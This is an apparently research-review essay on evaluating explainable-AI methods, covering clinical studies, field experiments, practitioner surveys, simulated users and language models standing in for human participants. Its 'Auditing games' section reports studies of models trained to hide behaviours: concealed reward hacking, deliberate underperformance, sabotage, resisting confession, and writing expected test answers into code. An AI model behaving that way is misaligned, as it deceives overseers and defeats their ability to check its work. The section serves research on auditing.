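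The evidence for example-based explanations in general is weaker than the review by Din and colleagues suggests. They call an experiment by Mertes and colleagues the strongest support for these explanations. Its 118 participants saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of feature attribution, and those who saw counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, as the study's title makes clear. The review still counts them as clinicians, and they are its largest group, about one in seven of the 861 in total. By contrast, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 studies because their participants had no relevant knowledge of the task.

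Slowing clinicians down does not by itself improve their decisions. In the breast-imaging experiment, clinicians took longer and were less accurate with the most detailed display. Bergomi and colleagues timed two clinicians, one of whom spent longer on the patients with wrong predictions but still agreed with 90% of the predictions overall. Clinicians probably need to spend the extra time on something that could change their minds, such as the evidence for a different diagnosis.

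A second set of evidence also takes time to read. If it added 30 seconds to each film, a radiologist who reads 100 films a day would need another 50 minutes. The delay might be worthwhile for the few films on which the AI is likely to be wrong, but someone would have to identify those films first. Busy clinicians may also ignore the extra material. In the one live emergency-department trial that Din and colleagues found, heatmaps did not change doctors' decisions.

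## Explanations in deployed systems and in practitioners' accounts

The emergency-department study had no comparison group, did not measure changes in diagnosis, and did not use Grad-CAM, so it does not show that heatmaps left doctors' decisions unchanged. Din and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a live deployment in which 45 physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not alter their diagnoses.

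### The emergency-department deployment

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that two emergency departments in San Diego introduced in March 2020. For each pixel of a chest X-ray, a neural network estimated the probability of consolidation (fluid or other material replacing the air in the lung). Doctors saw these probabilities as colours on a copy of the X-ray, next to the original. The network had an accuracy of 81.6% in earlier tests, but it had learned from X-rays taken before the pandemic, so this figure may not apply to patients with COVID-19.

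Carlile and colleagues showed doctors the model's prediction as a heatmap, whereas a Grad-CAM heatmap explains a prediction. They could have displayed a single probability, but they chose the heatmap so that doctors would weigh it against what else they knew about the patient. No doctor saw the prediction in any other form, so the study can't measure what the heatmap added.

For about a month, research assistants working remotely asked doctors up to three questions about individual X-rays. They collected 202 responses from 24 senior physicians and 21 trainees. In 178 responses, the doctor agreed that the tool was easy to use. In 41 responses (20%), the doctor said it had contributed to a decision. The most common contributions were to the treatment plan (12 responses), the choice of tests (11) and how long the patient stayed in the department (11). Only six responses (3% of the total) mentioned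 the final diagnosis.

The heatmaps seem to have had a small influence, but the survey can't establish how small. Several doctors reported ordering a COVID-19 test because of the heatmap and getting a positive result. Others noticed faint signs of disease that they had missed. But a heatmap could also count as a contribution if it merely confirmed what a doctor already thought. The survey was optional, and doctors who liked new technology may have answered more often. The heatmap also took an average of four minutes to appear, by which time a busy doctor might have read the X-ray and moved on.

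Carlile and colleagues call the reported influence modest and take it as a reminder that doctors' trust in a model and use of it depend on more than its accuracy. They planned to follow the survey with a randomised trial. They did not find that diagnoses stayed the same, so they don't explain why that would happen. Din and colleagues nevertheless count the survey as one of four studies in which explanations had no effect on decisions, and rate it at low risk of bias.

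### Testing an explanation in live use

Din and colleagues classify only four of their 51 studies as prospective deployments with real or nearly real patients. One is the emergency-department survey. Another is the fetal ultrasound study by Bashir and colleagues, in which clinicians judged whether explanations were useful. In a third, by Liu and colleagues, clinicians at three centres graded the narrowing of neck arteries more accurately with an explainable AI. Din and colleagues don't report whether those clinicians also worked with the AI's grade alone. None of the 51 studies examined whether clinicians learn over time when to trust a model, or whether they stop reading its explanations, and few reported patient outcomes.

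No hospital deployment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have separated the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of AI for diseases of the digestive system, still calls for such studies. It recommends comparing predictions shown alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. It also recommends recording when clinicians override the AI.

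The emergency departments in San Diego could have run a comparison like this by showing doctors a single probability for half the X-rays, chosen at random, and the heatmap for the rest. Suppose the model was wrong on 18% of X-rays, and doctors caught 50% of its mistakes with the probability and 60% with the heatmap. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 390 mistakes per group to have a good chance of detecting this difference, or about 4,300 X-rays in all. The tool processed 1,855 X-rays during the study period, and at that rate the trial would take between two and three months. In practice it would take longer, because each doctor reads many X-rays, so the decisions are not independent. Someone would also have to establish the correct diagnosis for each patient.

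### Two field experiments in other organisations

The closest thing to such a trial outside medicine took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ideas to address social problems. In Lane (2025), *The Narrative AI Advantage*, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 real entries to a global health competition. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, some evaluators worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of adding the rationale.

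The researchers later concluded that recommendations alone improved decisions, and that adding a rationale made evaluators follow the advice more often without improving their decisions further. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* adds that evaluators who saw a rationale were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong, which resembles what Bansal and colleagues found with online workers. However, the researchers had earlier reported that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, so the conclusion about rationales may depend on how they analysed the data. Most of the evaluators were not experts, and experts might respond differently. The rationales were also persuasive text from a language model, so the result may not apply to other kinds of explanation, such as heatmaps.

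Employees at the fashion company Tapestry accepted more advice from a model they could not understand than from one they could. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied the staff who decide how many products to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, the advice came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and for the rest it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The two models were about equally good, but when employees felt very uncertain, they followed the machine-learning model more and performed better with it.

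In interviews, employees described trying to work out why the simple model had made a surprising recommendation. They often invented a story to explain it, then overruled the model because of that story. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, reports that this led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. The employees predicted sales for a living but overestimated how well they understood a very simple formula, which suggests that experts won't necessarily use an explanation well.

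Still, the experiment compared two models that gave different advice, not one model with and without an explanation. Employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and DeStefano and colleagues think this knowledge made its advice easier to accept. Testing the same model both ways might show a smaller difference, or none.

### What hospital staff do with explanations

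Interviews can reveal why people use or ignore an explanation, and whether it suits the way they work. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies that asked hospital staff about systems with explanations. Most of the systems predicted a risk, such as complications after surgery. Only four were in routine use. They warned of malnutrition, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), delirium and general deterioration, and all listed the features that mattered most to the prediction.

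Staff mainly used explanations to check whether the system's output made sense. This is reasonable, but people tend to check an output against what they already believe. In one study of a system for kidney patients, doctors became less distrustful when the system agreed with them. A doctor who has made the same mistake as the model would find its explanation reassuring and could become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

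Many staff had trouble reading SHAP charts. They wanted a short summary, simple plots, colour coding, and related features grouped together. They also wanted to know what to do about the risk. One participant in a study of paediatric intensive care said it would be hard to do the necessary "mental gymnastics" at three in the morning. Controlled experiments rarely reproduce this problem, because participants usually have time to read and no other patients waiting.

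Whether staff accepted a system also depended on more than its explanations. Physicians generally acted on the sepsis warnings whether or not they understood the machine learning behind them. Dietitians reported that the malnutrition system found patients they might otherwise not have seen until the sixth day. But it calculated scores at fixed times, sometimes before important data had arrived, and it added work by flagging patients the dietitians considered low risk. At a Danish heart-monitoring centre, staff had stopped using an earlier alarm because it was wrong too often, and a better explanation would probably not have kept it in use.

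Practitioners may soften their criticism in these accounts out of politeness. Van Dort and colleagues found that almost none of the 16 studies adequately described the relationship between the researchers and the people they interviewed. A nurse may hesitate to tell an interviewer who helped build a system that its explanations are useless.

Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) studied how clinicians responded to an AI that recommended treatments for sepsis. According to the summary in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), clinicians found the AI more useful and had more confidence in it when it showed which features its recommendations were based on. While thinking aloud, they found comparisons between alternative treatments particularly persuasive.

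The clinicians often weighed the parts of a recommendation against their own judgement and the patient's circumstances, rather than accepting or rejecting it as a whole. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation. For example, a doctor might agree to give more fluid but choose a smaller dose and wait an hour before deciding on a drug. An experiment that records only whether the doctor agreed with the AI would miss most of this decision. But careful negotiation does not guarantee better treatment, and the higher ratings for explained advice are evidence about clinicians' confidence, not patient outcomes.

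Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a planned system that would warn cardiologists when a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. They had hoped to test it in real use, but it was not yet in operation, so participants discussed three fixed explanations of one prediction for one patient:

- a SHAP chart
- a counterfactual explanation
- an "anchor", an if–then rule meant to state conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same

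Most participants preferred the SHAP chart because they found it intuitive. This does not necessarily contradict the complaints in the review by Van Dort and colleagues, because a chart can be the favourite of three and still be hard to read on a busy ward. The researchers also used a single case with only seven clinical measurements, and a chart for a system with dozens of features would be more crowded.

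Participants found the anchor too superficial. They valued the counterfactual because it suggested possible actions, but Haas and colleagues warn against deriving treatment from it without careful constraints. Suppose the counterfactual is that the predicted risk would be low if one blood value were lower. This is a fact about the model, and a drug that lowers the value might do nothing for the patient's heart, because the value could be a sign of the problem rather than its cause. Clinicians can easily miss this distinction, and asking how satisfied they are with the explanation will not show whether they have.

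Haas and colleagues suggest a quick overview with more detail for those who want it. This would meet the needs both groups of professionals described, but nobody in these interviews made decisions with and without it. It is also uncertain how many professionals receive explanations at all. Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 people in computing and healthcare in which only 11 received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

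### The people who build the systems

In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations mostly used explanations internally, to help engineers debug their models, and seldom for the people the models affected. In the same year, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists, despite their expertise in machine learning, sometimes misunderstood and misused explanation tools they were enthusiastic about.

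Moshkovitz and colleagues later surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Half named domain experts outside machine learning as an intended audience, and 62% named people who work in machine learning. Many projects probably had both audiences, since respondents could choose more than one answer. Explanations may have spread beyond engineering teams since 2020, but the two studies had different respondents and asked different questions.

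Respondents often chose their methods for convenience. Eighteen of the 34 cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research. Feature attribution was the most common choice, but the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques. Two teams with the same problem could easily show their users different explanations just because they had found different software packages first.

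The table shows how respondents checked that their explanations were correct. Its last column covers nine other people who used only interpretable models, which are simple enough to follow directly. Respondents could give several answers.

| Check | Used explanation methods (34) | Used only interpretable models (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 (44%) | 5 (56%) |
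| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 (38%) | 4 (44%) |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 (35%) | 0 |
| Ran a user study | 4 (12%) | 3 (33%) |
| Did not check, but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations | 5 (15%) | 0 |
| Did not check, and was unsure whether they were correct | 3 (9%) | 0 |

The most common check was to compare explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. The five people who assumed their explanations were correct also judged plausibility, but without consulting an expert. Altogether, eight of the 34 (24%) did not check correctness.

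Some of this neglect came from difficulty rather than indifference. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number found it hard to understand the results or explain them to users. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work. Someone who can't judge whether an explanation is right will also struggle to tell a doctor what to do with it.

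Even so, 26 of the 34 respondents reported that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly to achieve their goals, and only one reported no help. Some of this benefit is probably real. More than half wanted to find bugs or improve a model, and an engineer can test a suspicion from an imperfect explanation by changing the model and running it again. A doctor can't test a diagnosis that way. But 20 respondents wanted to increase trust, and an explanation can increase trust even if it is wrong.

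The survey is too small and selective to give reliable percentages for the profession. Even in a random sample, four user studies among 34 people would be compatible with a true share of about 5% to 27%. About 71% of respondents worked at universities and only 18% in industry, so the results are weak evidence about companies that sell AI to hospitals or banks. Moshkovitz and colleagues also note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

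## Planted faults and simulated users as substitutes for experts

Practitioners often want explanations to help them find bugs in a model, so some researchers test explanations by building a known fault into a model and checking whether people who have an explanation notice it. Jabbour and colleagues did this with clinicians, but researchers who plant a fault already know the right answer, so they can also recruit non-experts. Others have replaced the participants with a language model or an algorithm that learns the user's task. These substitutes can show that an explanation is useless more reliably than they can show that one is useful.

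### Faults that users don't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know which fault to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. To create faulty models, they added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to training images of one class. They called a model faulty if making the same change to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

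Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when a faulty model used it. But they also tended to highlight it when a sound model did not use it, so a user could reject a sound model by mistake. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of images without the tag gave no warning of the fault. Their figures support this less clearly, because heatmaps from the faulty and sound models looked only weakly similar for three of the four methods. However, an engineer rarely has a sound model for comparison, and an unusual heatmap isn't obviously wrong.

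They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge models that classify dog breeds. They warned some participants that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. The table shows participants' median rating of how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
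|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept-based (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty models. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept the user chooses, so someone has to suspect the tag before TCAV can reveal it. Even without a warning, the heatmaps and TCAV seem to have raised some doubt, since the faulty models scored 3 with these explanations and 4 without them. Müller's review found that saliency maps most helped people who were looking for faults, possibly also because these people knew there was something to find.

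*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to *Post hoc Explanations*, defends some explanation methods and proposes a way to measure how well each one detects an unknown signal. A good score would show that the explanation contains evidence of the signal, but not that a user would notice it.

Lay participants can see that a tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed. But Adebayo and colleagues accept that judging whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise, so lay participants can't replace radiologists when the fault is subtle and medical.

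### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a hidden behaviour, and teams try to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had learned to seek high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams discovered the objective. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, the models' inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

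Four teams are too few to compare explanation methods, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to replace the teams with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an agent in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Together, the person and the agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, and five models are too few to measure how much the agent contributed.

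Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, using two ways of training the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which gave the model many varied passages to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

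Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity were less useful. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

The agent sometimes had the evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The clinicians who saw heatmaps over the bones had much the same difficulty.

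Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that language models already had. For example, a model called Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. Another language model then predicted, for thousands of such behaviours, whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not improve these predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped in games with planted behaviours.

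Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour stands out because it adds a concept to the model's internal activity that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely showed which part of the prompt mattered. If they are right, a tool can do well in auditing games and still not help with the faults developers face.

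False alarms are another problem. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke, and mixed them with eight clean models. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. But it reported problems in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, and 60% of its checkable reports failed a check that the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

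A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws, though the people who wrote it knew which three kinds to look for. The prompt also named these kinds, so GPT-6 Astra was in a similar position to the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues had warned. It described the models very accurately, but its formulas had a median of 128 terms, so few clinicians could use them as explanations.

### An algorithm that learns the user's task

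Instead of planting a fault, researchers can measure how much an explanation contributes to a particular task. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, do this by training a simulated user:

1. They collect many examples of exactly what a participant would see, such as a person's data and a SHAP explanation, along with the right answer to the question the participant would face.
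2. They train a machine-learning model, the simulated user, to give the right answer from this information.
3. They test it on new examples, then repeat the process with other explanation methods and with no explanation.

If the simulated user is much more accurate with one explanation than with another, the first contains more information useful for the task. Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they compared the results with an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. The second was to say whether increasing a certain feature would raise the model's output. The third was to detect that someone had filled in missing values in the training data with the average. For each of the last two tasks, they recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition. Anchors are if–then rules, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

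| Task | Information | Simulated user's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of increasing a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect filled-in values | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
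| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Large differences between explanations in the simulation also appeared with people. With both the simulated user and the online workers, LIME was by far the best of the three methods for predicting the effect of a change and the worst for detecting filled-in values. A researcher could have used the simulation to choose a method for each task.

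The small differences did not carry over to people. SHAP slightly improved the simulated user's predictions of how increasing a feature would affect the output, but people did slightly worse with SHAP than without it, though not significantly. They may have assumed that increasing a feature with a positive score would raise the output, which is not always true of SHAP scores. The simulated user did not rely on that assumption, because it learned from examples how useful the scores were for prediction. Chen and colleagues warn that the method measures only the information in an explanation, not the biases that affect how people use it.

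Martin and colleagues later trained simulated users to detect card fraud. The simulations showed no significant difference between the three explanation methods, and the earlier experiment with professional analysts had found none either. The researchers take this as support for running simulations before expensive studies, but the support is weak because both comparisons could have missed a real difference.

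A simulated user also lacks professional knowledge. If almost every film with the scanner tag came from a sick patient, the simulated user would learn to believe the flag when the tag is coloured, while a radiologist might doubt it for the same reason.

### Language models in place of participants

Language models don't need training for each task and contain a good deal of medical knowledge, so researchers have tried giving them the instructions and questions they would give to people.

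In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 38 people and two language models used explanations to identify iris species and rated how helpful the explanations were. The researchers collected 38 sets of answers from each model to match the number of people. Both models' ratings, like people's, differed between cases with and without an explanation. But having an explanation affected people's accuracy and not GPT-4o's. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet replace human judges.

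GPT-4o's 38 sets of answers were also nearly identical. The published statistics imply that when it rated how understandable an explanation was, its scores typically varied by no more than about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. We can learn little from these ratings about how much people would disagree.

Language models might still rank explanations in the right order, even if their scores are wrong. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition that guarantees this for two explanations:

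|error₁ − error₂| < |human score₁ − human score₂|

Here each error is the language model's average score minus the human average for the same explanation. Suppose people score 70% with one explanation and 60% with another, and the language model scores 90% and 85%. Its errors are 20 and 25 points. They differ by 5 points, less than the 10-point difference between the human scores, so the language model ranks the two explanations in the same order as people do. But nobody knows the errors without running the human study.

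Kenny and colleagues compared 14 language models with the results of five human studies. In one of these studies, by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to correct a model's training data. They improved the model most with a display that combined information about the data with SHAP scores and decision rules, less with the information about the data alone, and least with the scores and rules alone. The rankings from 12 of the 14 language models correlated positively with this order, but only five of the correlations were clear.

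The 12 positive correlations out of 14 are weaker evidence than they seem, because random rankings would give about seven. Three displays can be ranked in six ways, and half of those correlate positively with the right order. Several of the language models also came from the same company and may make the same errors. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement user testing, not replace it.

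Predicting over-reliance matters more for safety, and language models have done badly at a related task. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used an earlier study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best language model's reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how much the question's subject affected reliance were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no effect would have given an error of 4.6 points.

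Wang and Hu tested fairly old open models, so newer ones might do better. But *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which simulated the participants in 12 well-known human studies, found that larger models did not reliably match people more closely. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that people and language models responded differently when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning. They recommend checking language models against people for every new use, which removes much of the saving. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 real participants and found hints of bias and a lack of depth.

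Some results from language models resemble those from people. In a forward simulation experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness*, two language models were right 35.8% of the time without an explanation and 39.2% with SHAP scores, metrics and a written explanation, but the difference was not significant. Their average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92. The fraud analysts showed a similar pattern, but noticing the similarity afterwards doesn't show that language models could have predicted the analysts' behaviour.

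### Who is the expert on a language model?

A radiologist is the domain expert for a chest X-ray, but it is less obvious who should judge an explanation of a language model's internal workings.

Researchers often describe these workings in terms of features, patterns of internal activity that respond to something in the text, such as mentions of a city. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used a language model to judge written descriptions of features and compared its judgements with those of three graduate students on 100 examples. The students read a description and chose which of three sets of texts it matched. The language model passed a statistical test of whether it could replace them. Students are a reasonable choice because this task mostly requires careful reading, though judging a description of a feature that responds to heart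 drugs might require a cardiologist.

The right participants also depend on who will use the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. They may represent everyday users fairly well, but not doctors who ask a language model about a patient.

In a safety audit, the expert is the person who investigates the model before release. This is usually a machine-learning specialist, so the ordinary definition of a domain expert doesn't fit. A game with professional auditors would still be close to an application-grounded test, because it measures how well they do their own job. If agents replace the auditors, the test is cheaper but no longer shows whether auditors benefit.

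Researchers who only want to understand how networks work should treat an explanation as a scientific hypothesis and test it with experiments, not user ratings. For example, Karvonen and colleagues suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading Gemma, so they changed the names and counted the mistakes, a test to which a survey of users would have added nothing.

This argument is sound for claims about the network itself, but it is not sufficient once someone uses the explanation to make a decision. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic used interpretability tools in its safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to investigate questions with no known answer, such as whether a model had recognised a test without saying so. People who read those reports to judge whether a model is safe are users of the explanations, so it matters whether the tools lead them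 to better conclusions.

The tools may add less than they appear to. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

### From cheap tests to real users

Because some substitutes require far more resources than others, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend using them in stages. Researchers first define a concrete task with domain experts. They then choose several explanation methods, along with alternatives that are not explanations. They narrow this list with formal tests, simulated users and simplified tasks, and test the remaining candidates with real users.

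Chen and Talwalkar describe a simplified task, designed with an expert on peer review, that resembled matching submitted papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed that the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. Another group, which saw highlighted phrases that the two documents shared, did best. These highlights did not explain the model, so a study that compared only explanation methods would have missed the most useful option.

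Planted faults are a good way to rule out methods meant for finding faults. If people see an explanation and still approve a model with an obvious fault, even after a warning, the explanation is unlikely to help them find a subtler one. Simulated users can rule out a method when the screen shows everything the task requires. Language models are not yet reliable enough to rule out a method by themselves, because their errors can reverse the ranking of two explanations.

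Researchers need to test a method with its intended users to confirm that it works. A planted-fault experiment can do this if the participants are those users, some of them work without the explanation, and some of the models are sound. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of fault the researchers thought to plant.

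## Why expert tests stay rare, and what laws and guidelines ask for

Researchers rarely test explanations with experts, partly because experts' time is expensive. Machine-learning conferences also mostly publish new methods, and many papers don't name a task that researchers could give an expert. European and American rules call for explanations in several settings, but none of those described below requires a company to show that the intended users understand an explanation or make better decisions with it.

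### Time, cost and ethics approval

*Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a seminar of 20 researchers at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, in spring 2025. One group there designed an experiment for intensive care, in which a nurse has to choose which of ten patients should get the only free bed. The nurse first chooses alone and then sees an AI's ranking of the patients by urgency. A baseline group of nurses sees only the ranking, a second group also sees counterfactual explanations, and a third sees feature attributions that compare the patients. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers would report the nurses' results separately for right and wrong rankings.

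This design would isolate the effect of the explanations and measure over-reliance, which few of the clinical studies did. As in the emergency-department example, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of AI mistakes that nurses catch takes about 390 mistakes per group. If each nurse makes 20 decisions and the AI is wrong in four of them, that means about 98 nurses per group and nearly 300 in all, or more, since one nurse's decisions tend to resemble each other. The median study in the review by Din and colleagues had ten clinicians. At two minutes per decision, 300 nurses would spend only about 200 hours in total, so finding and scheduling them would probably be harder than paying them.

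The seminar's group on hiring had a similar problem. They thought online workers could play job applicants, but doubted that anyone could convincingly play a hiring manager. Chen and Talwalkar, whose group worked on peer review and with the fraud analysts, describe such studies as time-consuming. Moshkovitz and colleagues also suggest, though only anecdotally, that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive.

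Access to experts may matter as much as money, since medical imaging teams often include a clinician and show explanations to experts fairly often. None of the 20 researchers at the Dagstuhl seminar listed a hospital affiliation, although two of the three case studies there were medical.

Ethics approval is another obstacle, but there is little evidence that it prevents many studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an advantage of formal evaluation that it doesn't need such approval, and even the survey of practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues needed approval from a review board at Harvard. None of the reviews measured how many studies such boards delay or stop. The burden is probably light for an experiment with archived X-rays and much heavier for one with live patients.

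### What conferences reward

Most recent conference papers on explainability propose a new method, and few include a user study. An author who can publish with a computed score has little reason to spend months recruiting radiologists. Pičulin and colleagues therefore want the AI community to hold user studies to higher standards, value good ones more, and rely less on formal evaluation. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in itself.

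User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, where participants presumably cost just as much, so a field's expectations of its authors seem to matter. However, most of those studies recruit lay people, so the comparison is weaker evidence about experts.

Reviewers can't be the only cause, though. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that he and several colleagues organised a 2023 workshop to attract papers on practical uses of explanations, but received few. Researchers who expect the main conferences to prefer new methods may never start an applied project, and a later workshop can't change that decision. The organisers then wondered whether successful applications were hidden inside companies or in other academic fields, so they surveyed practitioners.

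### Vague goals and too many measures

A researcher who promises "transparency" hasn't said whether to test a heatmap with radiologists, patients or hospital managers, or what result would count as failure. Hullman and her co-authors argue that anyone who proposes an explanation method should specify a task that it improves and describe how people would use it to do that task better. Once a paper does that, it is largely clear who the participants should be.

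Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 76% of the papers they surveyed claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit by experiment, such as finding faults in a model. Only 11% claimed a user study, so most of the authors who claimed a benefit must have demonstrated it themselves or by computation. That may be enough for a tool that only its inventors will use, but it can't show how a radiologist would use the tool.

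Researchers with a clear task still have to decide what to measure. Timo Speith told the Dagstuhl seminar that he had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications. Some were the same property under different names, and some names referred to more than one property. Even "understanding" can mean understanding the explanation, the output or the model. A nurse, for example, could read a SHAP chart correctly and still not know when the model is likely to fail.

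The lack of agreed measures especially harms expert studies, because they are small and often convincing only when combined. If one team measures trust by questionnaire and another counts how often doctors change their answers, nobody can pool the results. Nava Tintarev, another speaker at the seminar, noted that researchers have rarely repeated each other's experiments on explanations.

Poor reporting makes this worse. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that many user studies leave out participants' characteristics, parts of the procedure or the measures used. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that researchers report what participants know about the domain, AI and data analysis, and that they test this knowledge instead of asking participants to rate it themselves. It also recommends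 repeating existing experiments with different groups. Repeating one with experts would take less preparation than designing a new study, since the materials already exist.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating each formal score as a hypothesis. For example, a researcher would first check that more stable explanations help people with a particular task, and only then use stability as a substitute for user tests on that task. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix, this approach depends on someone running the expensive experiments first.

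### Models that are meant to explain themselves

Some researchers skip user tests because they consider their model interpretable by design. Suh and colleagues found this argument in several papers. Many more could use it, since about half of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined claim to be mainly about such models.

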